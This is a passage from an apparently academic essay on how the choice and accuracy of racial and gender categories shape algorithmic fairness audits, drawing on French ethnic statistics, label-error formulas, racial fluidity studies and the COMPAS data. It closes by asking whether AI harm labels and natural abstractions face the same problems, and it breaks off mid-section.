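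Imprecision is as much a reason to improve the categories as to abolish them. The 2024 federal standard gave Middle Eastern people a separate category, which would have settled the question that North Carolina's lawyer could not answer. The colour-blind principle does not depend on imprecision, because it would also count against a preference based on perfectly drawn categories. Bernstein notes that the ruling covers sorting individuals to allocate benefits, and that the collection of racial data by the Census Bureau and social scientists is legally secure for now. An audit that only describes a lender's decisions is therefore at less legal risk from the ruling than a method that adjusts applicants' scores by race.

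Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, argues that colour-blindness also hides the causes of inequality. The paper draws on the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, who described several habits of thought that make racial inequality look reasonable. One is to treat it as natural, for example by saying that neighbourhoods are segregated because people want to live near others like themselves, without mentioning decades of discriminatory housing policy. The warning about how people explain disparities is fair, but many colour-blind liberals know the history and still think that official labels do more harm than good.

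### France without racial statistics

France applies a version of the colour-blind principle. Its constitution guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion. In 2007 its parliament passed an article that would have let researchers process data revealing people's racial or ethnic origins. The Constitutional Council struck the article down because it was unrelated to the immigration bill it was attached to. In a passage quoted in Vie publique's *Faut-il élaborer des statistiques ethniques*, the Council also said that studies of diversity and discrimination may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race.

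In practice, the restriction is less strict. The French statistical society, SFdS (2009), records that the national data regulator still allowed some survey questions on ethnicity after the ruling, because researchers persuaded it that they could not study their subject while ignoring such a powerful factor. French statisticians have also long used nationality as a substitute. According to a ministry's reply to the parliamentarian Bourg-Broc, since 1871 the census has distinguished foreigners, people born French and people who became French, and a family survey attached to the 1999 census asked where people's parents were born.

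France's census began asking about parents' birthplace in 2025. Droits & Libertés' *Recensement 2025 un changement qui divise* (2025) reports that the question followed a recommendation from the Defender of Rights, an official who handles discrimination complaints. Several trade unions and anti-racist groups urged people not to answer. The Human Rights League (LDH) sets out their case in *Recensement de la population* (2026), which says that nobody has named a policy that needs the data, and that the forms pass through town halls, where someone might be tempted to read them. These groups want to fight discrimination, but they fear what a future government might do with a record of who descends from immigrants.

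### Groups learned from segregation

Benthall and Haynes share some of the colour-blind camp's unease about racial labels, but they think software that ignores race will reproduce the racial inequality in its data. They also think software that uses racial labels, even to reduce inequality, will reify them, which means treating a product of social practice as a fact of nature. They propose that an algorithm should find segregated groups without being given racial labels.

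Sociologists usually measure segregation by comparing where Black and white people live, which already requires racial labels. Benthall and Haynes start instead from features that lead people to assign a race, such as skin colour, social class and national origin. Their method has four steps:

1. Record each person's features as a list of ones and zeros.
2. Add up the lists for everyone in a district, and rescale the totals so that districts of different sizes are comparable.
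3. Find the combination of features that varies most between districts. Statisticians call this the first principal component.
4. Score each person on that combination and put everyone above a chosen threshold in one group. The result replaces the race column as A.

Suppose that 80% of people in one district have darker skin and 70% are poor, compared with 10% and 20% in another. Left-handed people make up 10% of both. The districts differ by 0.7 on skin colour, 0.5 on poverty and 0 on handedness. Scaling these differences so that their squares sum to one gives weights of 0.81, 0.58 and 0. Adding the weights for each person's traits gives a score of 1.39 for a poor person with darker skin, 0.81 for a richer person with darker skin and 0.58 for a poor person with lighter skin.

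The groups depend heavily on the threshold. A threshold of 0.7 puts everyone with darker skin in the group, but a threshold of 1 includes only those who are also poor, so an audit could miss a bank that mistreats Black lawyers. Someone also has to choose the features, and data on skin colour might have to come from photographs, which many people would find more intrusive than a tick box.

Benthall and Haynes also sketch a version for social networks that looks for the features that vary most between pairs of connected people. They had not built or tested either version. They suggest checking the learned groups against ordinary racial labels, so the first test would still require the labels that the method is meant to avoid.

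Hanna and colleagues agree with the diagnosis and like the idea of fitting the groups to a particular inequality, but they raise three objections. First, race is already used to sort people and has real power, so a substitute sidesteps what an auditor needs to measure. Second, they doubt that groups based on where people live would make sense in courts, schools or workplaces, where race operates differently. Third, people will interpret race-like groups as race anyway, just as customers of ancestry-testing companies often do with their results, despite geneticists' warnings that genetic ancestry is not race. If so, the method could reify race as much as a census form does, with the added authority of an algorithm that appears to have discovered the groups in the data.

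### Measuring places instead of people

Another proposal is to record the conditions in which people live. Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, define a social determinant as a feature of a shared setting, such as a neighbourhood or an institution, that social forces substantially shape. If the feature is an average over people, the setting's boundaries must not be based on the characteristic being averaged. A postal code does not qualify, but school funding in that postal district does and, unlike the code, is something a government can improve.

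Tang and colleagues combined US census data from California with the Area Deprivation Index, which ranks places by socioeconomic disadvantage. The median annual income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle ones and $18,800 in the most deprived. A fairness metric that puts all these women in one group would hide these differences. Part of the pattern is built into the index, though, since a measure of economic disadvantage will be higher where people earn less.

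Tang and colleagues' medical example is more informative. They examined about 54,000 breast-screening records from OSF HealthCare, a US hospital system that applies one screening guideline everywhere. White women in deprived areas had their first screening, on average, more than three years later than white women in affluent areas. Tang and colleagues then simulated 10,000 new screenings in a deprived area. When women were screened at the ages usual there, the screenings caught about 1,367 cancers early. When women were screened at the ages usual in affluent areas, they caught 1,461, or 7% more. Tang and colleagues do not claim to have shown what causes the delay.

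They also propose a metric called social determinant parity, which compares outcomes across levels of deprivation instead of racial groups. On its own, it could miss ordinary racial discrimination. For example, a lender might approve 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants in both a rich district and a poor one. If each district has equal numbers of Black and white applicants, the approval rate is 60% in both, so the metric shows no disparity despite the 20-point racial gap.

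Tang and colleagues give a good reason not to audit by race alone. In their model of college admissions, reserving places for a minority can disadvantage other applicants from poor regions, who must then compete with richer applicants for fewer open places. But the model assumes that race does not affect academic preparation within a region, and they acknowledge that this leaves out discrimination inside schools. The new measures would therefore be more useful alongside data on race than in place of it. Tang and colleagues themselves needed such data to show how much incomes vary among African American women.

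### Protecting groups that nobody has named

Some computer scientists have tried to do without group labels altogether. One approach, called distributionally robust optimization, protects every group above a certain size. If the smallest group to protect is a share α of the population, the developer trains the model to reduce

the largest average loss of any group that contains at least a share α of the population

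Loss measures how wrong the model is about a person. The developer does not have to check every possible group, because the worst-off group consists of the people with the largest losses.

Suppose that a model serves 1,000 people, with a loss of 1 for 100 of them and 0.1 for the other 900. The average loss is only 0.19. Now let α be 20%. The worst possible group of 200 contains the 100 people with a loss of 1 and 100 others, so its average loss is 0.55. No group of at least 200 people can have a higher average loss, whether it is defined by race, religion or something no census records. Training the model to lower the 0.55 improves the guarantee for all these groups.

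The 200 people may have nothing in common except that their behaviour is hard to predict, in which case training prioritises a group that no one discriminates against. A minority that makes up 2% of the population gets little protection from the guarantee unless α is very small, and then a few outliers can dominate the training.

In a related approach, an auditor searches for groups that a simple rule can describe. With ten yes-or-no features, a rule can require a yes, require a no or ignore each feature, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible groups. The auditor trains a second program to find groups for which the program being audited is often wrong, instead of checking every group. This can reveal problems that no standard category would show, but only if the recorded features can describe the people affected.

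Both approaches depend on the outcome the developer chose to predict. A version of the hospital tool that predicted costs equally well for every large group would still have referred too few Black patients for extra care, because it would have treated lower spending as a sign of better health. Methods that don't use group labels may reduce a disparity, but they cannot measure its size.

### Whether counting hardens a category

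People who would refuse the categories and people who would replace them often also argue that counting people by category strengthens the categories. Hacking's looping effect is one possible explanation, since people who learn that an official label applies to them may organize under it or use it to claim benefits.

Hanna and colleagues cite Melissa Nobles, who studied how censuses help create the racial boundaries they record. Bernstein claims that few Americans thought of themselves as "Hispanic" before the US federal directive of 1977. Universities later copied the directive's categories and favored some of them in admissions, which gave applicants a practical reason to tick those boxes.

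But looping can also make a category less rigid. The Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967, and Benthall and Haynes describe how interracial parents then pressed institutions to recognize their children as mixed. In 2000 the census let people choose more than one race. The census also classified people from the Middle East as white for decades without persuading all of them that they were, since many ticked "some other race". Even the Hispanic example is hard to interpret, because immigration from Latin America rose over the same years and might have produced a common identity without a census category.

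Studies of individuals are also inconclusive. Saperstein and Penner found that Americans change their reported race as their social position changes, which would suggest that the categories are still fairly fluid after two centuries of counting. Benthall and Haynes note that other researchers attribute the changes to measurement error, though a study in Hungary similarly found that people of mixed descent were more likely to identify as Roma if they were in economic hardship.

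### What people conclude from a disparity

Psychologists have tested a narrower worry, that publishing a racial disparity can make people more willing to accept it. *Racial Disparities in Incarceration Increase Acceptance of Punitive Policies* (Hetey and Eberhardt, 2014) reported two experiments with white Americans. In the first, a researcher recruited 62 white voters at a train station in the San Francisco area and showed them a video of 80 mug shots (Slate, 2014). Black prisoners made up 25% of the photographs in one version and 45% in the other (EJI, *Study Finds Racial Disparities in Incarceration Drive Support for Harsh Criminal Justice*, 2014).

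The researcher then offered the voters a petition to soften California's three-strikes law, which imposed very long sentences for a third offence. Just over half of those who had seen fewer Black prisoners signed it, compared with 27% of those who had seen more, according to Mother Jones' *Whites Favor Harsh Sentencing Policies After Seeing Images of Black Prisoners*. In a New York City experiment, people also accepted harsher policies when the prison population looked "more Black".

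The effect in San Francisco is large but uncertain. If about 31 people saw each version, the 25-point gap has a standard error of 12 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point to nearly 50. Later research is mixed. *Structurally unjust*, a 2024 paper on how white Americans respond to such evidence, lists several studies in which information about disparities increased support for punishment and others in which it had no effect. It suggests that the problem is presenting disparities without explaining how they arise.

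However, an explanation may not always be enough. White readers who learn from an article that a disease mainly kills members of other groups might decide that they are in little danger and support fewer precautions, even if the article also explains the inequalities behind the deaths.

The prison experiments measured support for policies, not whether people had come to see race as more natural or fixed, so they are weak evidence of reification. They still give auditors a reason to think about how they publish, because published figures may affect which policies readers support. This risk is small when a bank sends its figures to a regulator, but a good deal greater when a headline refers to "high-risk Black defendants."

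### Separate models for women and men

*Sex in the medical machine* (Ichikawa, Boulicault and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing reification. It examines three projects that used machine learning to study Alzheimer's disease in women and men separately. Ichikawa and colleagues argue that such "pink" and "blue" algorithms hide scientific disagreement about sex differences, obscure social causes of the disease and reinforce the division of people into two sexes. Readers are likely to take sex as a biological cause even if the developers claimed only to predict.

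Suppose the women in a dataset had spent fewer years at school than the men, and that less schooling goes with a higher risk of dementia. If the dataset omits schooling, the women's model will predict more dementia than the men's, and a doctor who sees only the two predictions may attribute the difference to female biology.

Ichikawa and colleagues interpreted three cases closely, but they did not measure what doctors or patients came to believe. Their examples also use sex to make predictions about patients, whereas an audit uses it to check predictions a model has already made. An auditor who found that the "pink" model made more errors could use the sex column to argue against separate models. As a simple precaution for any dataset, Benthall and Haynes suggest recording who assigned each racial label, when and in what circumstances. Readers are less likely to mistake race for a fact of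 nature if the column is labelled "race, as judged by the arresting officer in 2014" instead of just "race".

### The cost of not counting

France offers a rough test of whether racial categories weaken when the state avoids counting them. Experiments with matched applications show clear discrimination there, and even the groups that oppose the new census question cite these experiments. French employers and landlords evidently sort people by race without help from the census. Official counting might have made the categories stronger, but avoiding it has not made them disappear.

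French researchers who rely on parents' birthplace can miss much of this discrimination. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, and employers see 800 as white and 200 as Black or Arab. They call back 30% of the first group and 15% of the second, a gap of 15 points. Of the 200, only 120 have parents born in Africa. The other 80 come from families that have lived in France longer or from overseas territories such as Martinique. Of the 800, 40 also have parents born in Africa, because their grandparents were settlers in Algeria.

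A researcher who sorts by parents' birthplace finds a callback rate of 18.8% for the 160 applicants with parents born in Africa and 28.6% for everyone else. The measured gap of 9.8 points is about a third smaller than the real one, and it will shrink further with each generation as more people who face discrimination have parents born in France.

Missing answers are a smaller problem so far. The Connexion's *French census criticised for question on parental birthplace* reports that about 80% of people answered the optional question in 2025. But if the campaign against the question mostly persuades children of immigrants not to answer, the people it is meant to protect will be the hardest to identify in the data.

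The campaigners would rather rely on matched applications and on fieldwork, such as studies of police identity checks. Matched applications have the advantage of using invented people, so the method labels no real person. It still needs racial or ethnic categories, because someone must choose names that employers will read as French or North African. It also detects only unequal treatment of people who look the same on paper. It would probably have missed the bias in the hospital tool, which presumably gave patients with the same expected costs the same score, regardless of their names.

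## How much the choice of category changes a measured disparity

In the French example, a researcher who sorted job applicants by their parents' birthplace found a gap of 9.8 points, while the gap between the groups as employers sorted them was 15 points. Defenders of official categories can accept this error because the researcher still detected the discrimination. The earlier loan example shows when a different classification could hide discrimination entirely, or even make the favoured group appear disadvantaged. In that example, the lender approved 300 of 500 people in group 0 (60%) and 200 of 500 in group 1 (40%), a gap of 20 points.

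### Mistakes unrelated to the decision

Suppose a clerk records some applicants in the wrong group, and the lender approves these people as often as everyone else in their true group. Write p₀ and p₁ for the true approval rates. Write c₀ for the share of people recorded in group 0 who belong there, and c₁ for the same share in group 1. Each recorded group is now a mixture:

recorded rate in group 0 = c₀p₀ + (1 − c₀)p₁

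recorded rate in group 1 = c₁p₁ + (1 − c₁)p₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

recorded gap = (c₀ + c₁ − 1) × (p₀ − p₁)

If 85% of the labels in each recorded group are right, the factor in the first bracket is 0.7. The recorded approval rates are 57% and 43%, so 20 points become 14. The résumé example followed the same rule. Recruiters judged applicants' gender correctly 90% of the time, which gives a factor of 0.8, and a gap of 10 points by perceived gender became 8 points by self-reported gender. ("Right" here means right about whichever aspect of race or gender the auditor set out to measure.)

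On average, mistakes of this kind cannot create a gap. They can reverse one only if c₀ and c₁ add up to less than 1, which would make the labels worse than random guessing. An auditor who finds a gap despite inaccurate labels can therefore be fairly confident that the true gap is larger, provided the mistakes are unrelated to the decision.

Labels in face datasets give some idea of how often people disagree about a person's race. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) compares four collections of photographs that researchers use to test software for racial bias. All four sort faces into roughly the same categories (Black, White, East Asian and South Asian). Khan and Fu trained a separate program on the labels in each collection, then tested it on the other three. One program's accuracy fell from 90% on its own collection to an average of 72% on the others, and another's fell from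 93% to 81%. The other two each fell by four or five percentage points.

If two sets of labels for two groups agreed only 81% of the time, the factor would be 0.62, and a 20-point gap would be measured as about 12 points. That probably exaggerates the problem, because some of the disagreement comes from the programs' own mistakes. Khan and Fu tried to separate those mistakes from differences between the collections by splitting each collection into thirds. Programs trained on different thirds of one collection had far fewer faces to learn from, but they mostly agreed with each other more than programs trained on different collections did. Khan and Fu conclude that the collections follow different rules for assigning race. But the thirds of a collection also share a source of photographs, so the test cannot fully rule out differences in the faces themselves.

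The disagreements also clustered on particular people and ethnic groups. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the four programs was 0.96 for Korean faces and 0.94 for Icelandic ones, but 0.58 for Ethiopian faces, 0.47 for Filipino faces and 0.35 for Balochi faces, from western South Asia. These scores are rough because Khan and Fu had only 27 to 49 photographs of each group. If face-recognition software also makes more errors on the faces that annotators find hard to classify, the labelling mistakes are related to the outcome, and the formula above does not apply.

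### Mistakes that depend on the decision

Suppose the clerk records 20 of group 0's 200 rejected applicants as members of group 1 and records everyone else correctly. Group 0 then has 300 approvals among 480 people (62.5%), and group 1 has 200 among 520 (38.5%). The gap grows to 24 points, although only 2% of the labels are wrong. If the clerk had moved 20 approved applicants instead, the gap would have shrunk to 16 points. If the lender had approved half of each group, there would have been no true gap, but moving 20 rejected applicants would have produced a measured gap of 4 points.

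Erasing a large gap takes many more mistakes. With n people in each group, the clerk would have to move

x = n(p₀ − p₁)/(2 − p₀ − p₁)

approved members of group 0 into group 1. In the loan example, x is 100, or a third of all the people in group 0 who got a loan. Any more and group 1 would seem to do better.

When a program estimates people's race, its errors can be related to the loan decision. Critics of the CFPB's case against Ally had pointed to findings that such estimates overstated disparities, and *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) tries to explain why. It studies a common shortcut called thresholding, in which the auditor gives each person a single label if one estimated probability is high enough and drops everyone else, instead of using the probabilities as weights.

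One example has two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 members of group 0 and 30 of group 1, and the poor one has the reverse. An auditor who knows only people's addresses labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood as group 0 and everyone in the poor one as group 1. If the lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, the true approval rates are 70% for group 0 and 30% for group 1, but the auditor measures 100% and 0%. This happens because the auditor has counted group 1's successful applicants as group 0, and group 0's unsuccessful ones as group 1.

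The first two rows below use the lending policies from Chen and colleagues. The other two change how the lender treats neighbours from different groups. A positive gap favours group 0.

| Approved in rich area (group 0, group 1) | Approved in poor area (group 0, group 1) | True gap | Gap by threshold | Gap by weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
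| 80%, 70% | 30%, 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |
| 60%, 90% | 10%, 40% | −10 | 38 | 15 |

Thresholding exaggerates the gap in the first three rows. Weighting gives the right answer when the lender treats neighbours alike, but it underestimates the gap by more than a quarter in the third row, where the lender favours members of group 0 over their neighbours. This is a serious weakness, because many auditors are looking for exactly this kind of unequal treatment within a neighbourhood. In the last row, where the lender approves members of group 1 far more often than their neighbours, both methods get the sign of the gap wrong. Such lending is unusual, but an auditor could not have detected it from either method.

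Chen and colleagues prove that, in a large sample, the weighted estimate of a group's approval rate is wrong by

−(average covariance of membership and approval among people with the same Z)/(the group's share of the population)

where Z is the information behind the estimate, here the neighbourhood. The covariance is positive if members of the group do better than their neighbours. In the third row it is 0.021 for group 0 in both neighbourhoods. Group 0 makes up half the population, so the estimate of its approval rate is 4.2 points too low, and the estimate for group 1 is 4.2 points too high. The error disappears if the decision does not depend on group membership once Z is known. This happens automatically when an algorithm makes the decision and the auditor's Z includes all of the algorithm's inputs.

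They then tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record the race that applicants reported. The public file has no surnames, so they estimated race from the census tract alone. Thresholding underestimated the approval rates of Black and Hispanic applicants and got the white rate about right, so it overstated the disparity. This happened mainly because Black and Hispanic applicants had lower approval rates in areas where their own group was most concentrated, which are the areas where the method can label them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made the overstatement worse and increased the share of unlabeled applicants from 6.5% to 63%.

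Weighting understated the disparity in the same data, so the true disparity lay between the two estimates. An auditor with no race data could report both estimates as a rough range, but the true disparity can also fall outside that range, as the second row of the table shows.

### People whose recorded race changes

Losing a job can make a person less likely to get a loan. If it also changes the race that someone else records for them, recorded race is correlated with loan decisions even without clerical errors. *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States* (Saperstein and Penner, 2012) argues that job loss and similar changes in social position do affect recorded race. It uses the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed 12,686 Americans since 1979. In 17 of the survey's rounds, interviewers recorded each person's race as Black, White or Other at the end of the interview.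 The recorded race changed at least once for more than 20% of these people, and the changes followed changes in social position.

Two groups of sociologists published objections in 2016. Richard Alba and colleagues argued that the movement was small and occurred mostly among Hispanic and mixed-race people, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Former Visiting Scholars Saperstein and Alba in American Journal of Sociology*. *Still Searching for a True Race?*, the reply by Saperstein and Penner (2016), gives figures that partly support this. Interviewers had changed the recorded race of 87% of people who reported a Hispanic origin in 1979, but only 8% of everyone else. The interviewers had no "Hispanic" box, which probably explains much of the difference, though Saperstein and Penner doubt that adding one would have made the records stable.

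The other objection, from Rory Kramer and colleagues, was that simple recording errors could produce the same pattern, even though random errors have nothing to do with anyone's job. In *Racial Fluidity, Social Status, and Measurement Error*, the sociologist Gullickson showed how, using 10,000 invented people whose race never changes. A disadvantaged group makes up 10% of them and has an unemployment rate of 20%, compared with 10% for the rest. Gullickson then flipped 1% of the race labels at random in each of two survey rounds.

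Most people who appear to leave the disadvantaged group are members of the larger group who were mislabelled in the first round. Their unemployment rate is therefore about 11%, compared with 20% for those who appear to stay. A standard regression that controls for a person's earlier race will falsely show that people with jobs are more likely to leave the group. This effect disappears in a fixed-effects model, which compares each person only with themselves at other times.

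Saperstein and Penner's results are much weaker in models of this kind. In the whole sample, the estimated effect of long-term unemployment fell by more than half on all four of their measures (whether people identified themselves as white or as Black, and whether interviewers classified them as white or as Black). They also ran the models on several subgroups, and 28 of the 32 estimates for unemployment were still in the direction they expected, but only 10 were statistically significant even by a lenient standard. If anything, poverty seemed to make interviewers more likely to record someone as white.

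The claim about prison has held up less well. *The Race of a Criminal Record* (Saperstein and Penner) reported that people who had been to prison were more likely to be seen as Black. *Can Incarceration Really Strip People of Racial Privilege?* (Hannon and DeFina, 2016) used the same survey to compare interviews held in prison with interviews of the same people elsewhere. Among the 620 people who had ever been in prison, 61 were recorded as White in a smaller share of their prison interviews than of their interviews before they were first jailed, and 61 were recorded as White in a larger share. Saperstein and Penner replied that they had found an effect of arrest in a different survey, using fixed effects.

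Their best evidence that status can affect perceived race comes from an experiment they ran with Jonathan Freeman and others. People were more likely to classify a face as Black when it appeared above a janitor's overalls than above a business suit. Even when they chose "white" for the face above the overalls, they moved the computer mouse closer to the "Black" box on the way.

Status can therefore influence how people see race, but it seems to move few people between Black and white in survey records. Between 1979 and 2002, about 1.6% of the people in the survey switched between calling themselves Black and not doing so. As a rough calculation, the same rate in the loan example would be 16 people. Even if all 16 were rejected members of group 0 who moved to group 1, the already large gap of 20 points would rise only to 23.

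Hispanic identity is much less stable. The survey's designers classified 1,437 people as Hispanic in 1978, but only 467 of them (32%) counted as Hispanic on all three of the survey's measures. Among people who had reported a Hispanic origin in 1979, those who had experienced long-term unemployment or received welfare were more likely to call themselves Hispanic in 2002. When successful people stop using a label, their outcomes count towards another group's average, so a researcher who relies on self-reports will find a wider gap than one who asks where people's parents and grandparents were born.

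### Categories that combine several groups

Even when the labels are accurate, a group's average can conceal large differences within the group. Group 0's approval rate of 60% might come from 400 people approved at 65% and 100 approved at 40%. The smaller subgroup is approved no more often than group 1, and the 25-point gap within group 0 is wider than the 20-point gap the auditor reports between the groups.

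A change in the mix over time can also look like progress, even if the lender treats applicants as it did before. If the smaller subgroup grew to 200 of the 500 applicants, group 0's rate would fall to 55% and the reported gap would shrink from 20 points to 15.

Hospital records in the United States often list both Indian and Chinese patients as "Asian". *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) examined 418,000 emergency department visits using 26 narrower groups. It tested how well five risk scores, which doctors can use to decide on a patient's care, predicted three outcomes. According to Medical Xpress (2023), the scores' performance often differed more among subgroups of one broad category than between the broad categories. Chance would produce some of this difference, because measured performance varies more in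 small groups than in large ones, even when a score works equally well for everybody. But a hospital that checked only the broad categories could not tell whether it was failing one of the subgroups.

The make-up of a category can also affect the algorithm itself. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, trained six simple models on the COMPAS data to predict who would reoffend. None of them used race as an input, but Mickel varied whose records they learned from. For instance, one model for "white and non-white" defendants learned from white, Hispanic and "Other" records, and another from white and Hispanic records only. Overall accuracy hardly varied, staying between 67.4% and 68.0%, but the gaps between groups did:

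| Gap, in percentage points | Smallest across the six models | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, Black minus white | 20.7 | 25.4 |
| False positive rate, Hispanic minus white | 1.4 | 7.6 |
| Accuracy, white minus Black | −0.3 | 3.6 |

The large gap between Black and white defendants remained under every choice of category. The gap in accuracy was already small, and it changed sign in one model. The figures for Hispanic defendants look unstable partly because the group was so small. Mickel's percentages are consistent with a test group that included only 57 Hispanic defendants who did not reoffend. If so, the fall in their false positive rate from 22.8% to 15.8% is a difference of four people.

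Mickel's result differs from the loan calculation because the developer's choice of category changed how the models treated people. The labels of the people in the test group stayed the same, so an auditor would have reported each model's gaps correctly.

### Several measures of race in one survey

The most direct test of the choice of category is to measure the same people's race in several ways. Howell and Emerson's *So What "Should" We Use?* (2017) compared how well five measures, including the census categories, captured inequality in income, education and self-rated health. Skin tone did worst, according to Contexts' *Measuring Race to Measure Inequality*. This does not count against the use of skin type in "Gender Shades", because a camera responds to skin colour, while an employer may respond to many other things as well.

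*A Roadmap for Inequality Research* (Williams-Baron and Saperstein, 2026) reports a larger test with the same youth survey. The survey has four measures of race: a label from a 1978 screening interview, the origins people reported in 1979, the census-style boxes they ticked in 2002, and the interviewers' own judgments. Williams-Baron and Saperstein coded these in 29 ways and checked how well each accounted for differences in wages, salary, unemployment, depression and school discipline.

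The survey's guide recommends the screening label, and many researchers appear to use it. It performed worse than the best alternative on every outcome, for both women and men. The label combines the interviewer's observation with the father's race, the language spoken at home and the family surname, and its designers told interviewers to code Filipinos as Hispanic. It has only three values, and researchers often relabel the third, "non-Black, non-Hispanic", as "White".

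The choice of measure changed some conclusions about men's unemployment. Men who called themselves Black in 2002 had an estimated unemployment rate about 26% higher than men classified as Black by the screening label or their 1979 answers. White and Hispanic men were unemployed for almost the same share of weeks under the 2002 measure, 3.61% and 3.64%, but the difference between them had seemed to matter more under the two older measures. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the categories, because the 2002 question used different wording and people answered it much closer to the years in which the researchers measured unemployment.

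Models that combined self-reported race with the interviewers' judgments usually fitted the data better than models that used only one. Based on the 1979 answers, an estimated 29.2% of Black women had been suspended or expelled from school. When Williams-Baron and Saperstein added the interviewers' judgments to the model, the estimate fell to 21.9% for women who called themselves Black, and it was 25.4% for women whom interviewers always saw as Black. They interpret this as a sign that schools respond to how a student looks to others.

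That is plausible, but interviewers, not teachers, made these judgments, mostly after the women had left school. Most women in one category are presumably also in the other, so the model divides a shared disadvantage between the two. The lower figure therefore does not mean that the original disparity was overstated by a third.

No measure was best for everything. Williams-Baron and Saperstein conclude that researchers cannot choose one from the statistics alone and should explain their choice. A measure can even fit well for a bad reason. If people change their label after losing a job, a label recorded afterward will predict unemployment very well because it partly reflects the job loss.

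### When the choice reverses a gap

Careless labelling alone does not change the sign of a disparity. The sign changed for the accuracy gap in Mickel's models, which was only a few points wide, and for the estimates from addresses when the lender strongly favoured group 1 applicants over their neighbours. Merging a group that does well with one that does badly can also change the sign. In an earlier example, a lender's high approval rate for Asian applicants hid a 20-point gap between white and Black applicants. If the lender had approved 90% of Asian applicants instead of 80%, non-white applicants would have appeared to be 5 points ahead of white ones. An auditor can catch this by splitting the merged category, if the data allow it.

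The size of a gap is much easier to change, and it sometimes determines the result of a fairness test. The lender in the loan example fails the four-fifths test because group 1's approval rate is 67% of group 0's. If a quarter of the labels in each recorded group were wrong at random, the recorded approval rates would be 55% and 45%, and the lender would pass with a ratio of 82%. Anyone who applies a fixed cut-off should therefore ask how accurate the labels are, especially when the result is close.

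Labelling errors are unlikely to explain a wide gap between groups whose recorded race rarely changes. ProPublica's finding about COMPAS is a good test, because nobody knows how the sheriff's office assigned race. Suppose that 500 defendants recorded as Black and 500 recorded as white did not reoffend, and that 45% of the first group and 23% of the second had received medium or high risk scores. The formula then gives x = 83, so the true rates could be equal only if at least 83 of the 225 higher-scoring defendants recorded as Black were white people whom the office had mislabelled, with hardly any mistakes in the other direction. Errors on that scale seem very unlikely for Black and white defendants. The file's figures for Hispanic defendants are less reliable, since interviewers in the youth survey changed the recorded race of most people of Hispanic origin at least once.

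## Whether harm and intent are constructed as race and gender are

AI developers rely on labels for harm and intent that are much like the race column in the COMPAS data. To train or test a chatbot, a company has to mark its answers as harmful or harmless and decide whether each one gave the user what they intended. Hired annotators often do this work, or another AI model does. People who read the resulting scores may know as little about these labels as ProPublica's reporters knew about the sheriff's race labels.

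Whether these columns deserve the same distrust depends on what goes wrong with race and gender. The disputes over fairness metrics suggest four questions to ask about any concept that someone wants to put in a formula:

1. Does the result change between reasonable operationalizations? The résumé gap was 10 points by perceived gender and 8 by self-reported gender. Two sensible annotators might likewise disagree about whether a joke about a religion is harmful, and a chatbot's score would depend on which of them the company hired.
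2. Can a researcher change the variable while keeping what it supposedly affects fixed? Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny this for sex and choice of department. It is also doubtful for the harm in an insult, if the distress is part of the harm and not a result of it.
3. Does using the variable change the thing measured? People may come to identify with a census category. Users who know that a chatbot screens requests for bad intentions may describe their intentions differently.
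4. Who has standing to assign the values? Keyes objects to software that assigns people a gender. With harm, the developer, the user and a person whom the answer insults could each claim the final say.

The length of a table raises none of these problems. A tape measure and a laser give the same result, shortening the table does not change what length is, measuring the table does not change its length, and the person measuring needs no special standing.

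### The formalism trap

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes the formalism trap, in which computer scientists expect a formula to capture the full meaning of a social concept. Fairness depends partly on procedure. Firing a woman because of her race is illegal and firing her for stealing is not, although she loses her job either way. Fairness also depends on the setting, and people continue to dispute its meaning in courts and elections, so programmers who fix one definition in code take a side in that dispute.

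Harm is similar. A surgeon and an attacker may make the same cut, and people still argue over whether offensive speech harms anyone.

The four-fifths rule shows how a formula can replace the concept it came from. Selbst and colleagues point out that computer scientists turned the rule's 80% threshold into a formal measure of disparate impact. That measure leaves out the legal argument that follows, in which an applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminates less.

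But a formal model can clarify a concept even if no one uses it as a metric. The equation that links error rates to base rates shows why ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about COMPAS, and a reader can learn this without adopting either side's definition of fairness. Selbst and colleagues say that avoiding the trap doesn't require rejecting mathematics. They would ask which group's problem each definition solves and who had a say in choosing it.

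This is a good defence of theoretical work. It does not help a company that trains a chatbot to lower its harm score, because that company uses the formula as a metric. Theorists also can't control what others later do with their definitions.

### Natural abstractions

The most ambitious argument that harm and intent might escape the critique comes from the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical essay, fairly summarizes the hypothesis as holding that some compact summaries of the world capture the information needed for prediction, and that a wide variety of minds should converge on them. One theme of AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) is information at a distance. Someone across the room from a heater can learn a good deal from its temperature but almost nothing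 from the exact position of each molecule in it.

If harm is like temperature, developers did not invent it, and any sufficiently capable AI would acquire the concept from ordinary data. Annotators' labels would only have to show which concept is meant. Babies learn a new word from a few examples, which suggests that they had already distinguished the thing it names.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state conditions under which two minds are guaranteed to have translatable concepts. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two parts of the world, such as separate regions of a gas, and Λ is a summary, such as the gas's temperature. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

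**Mediation** means that the parts are independent once the summary is known:

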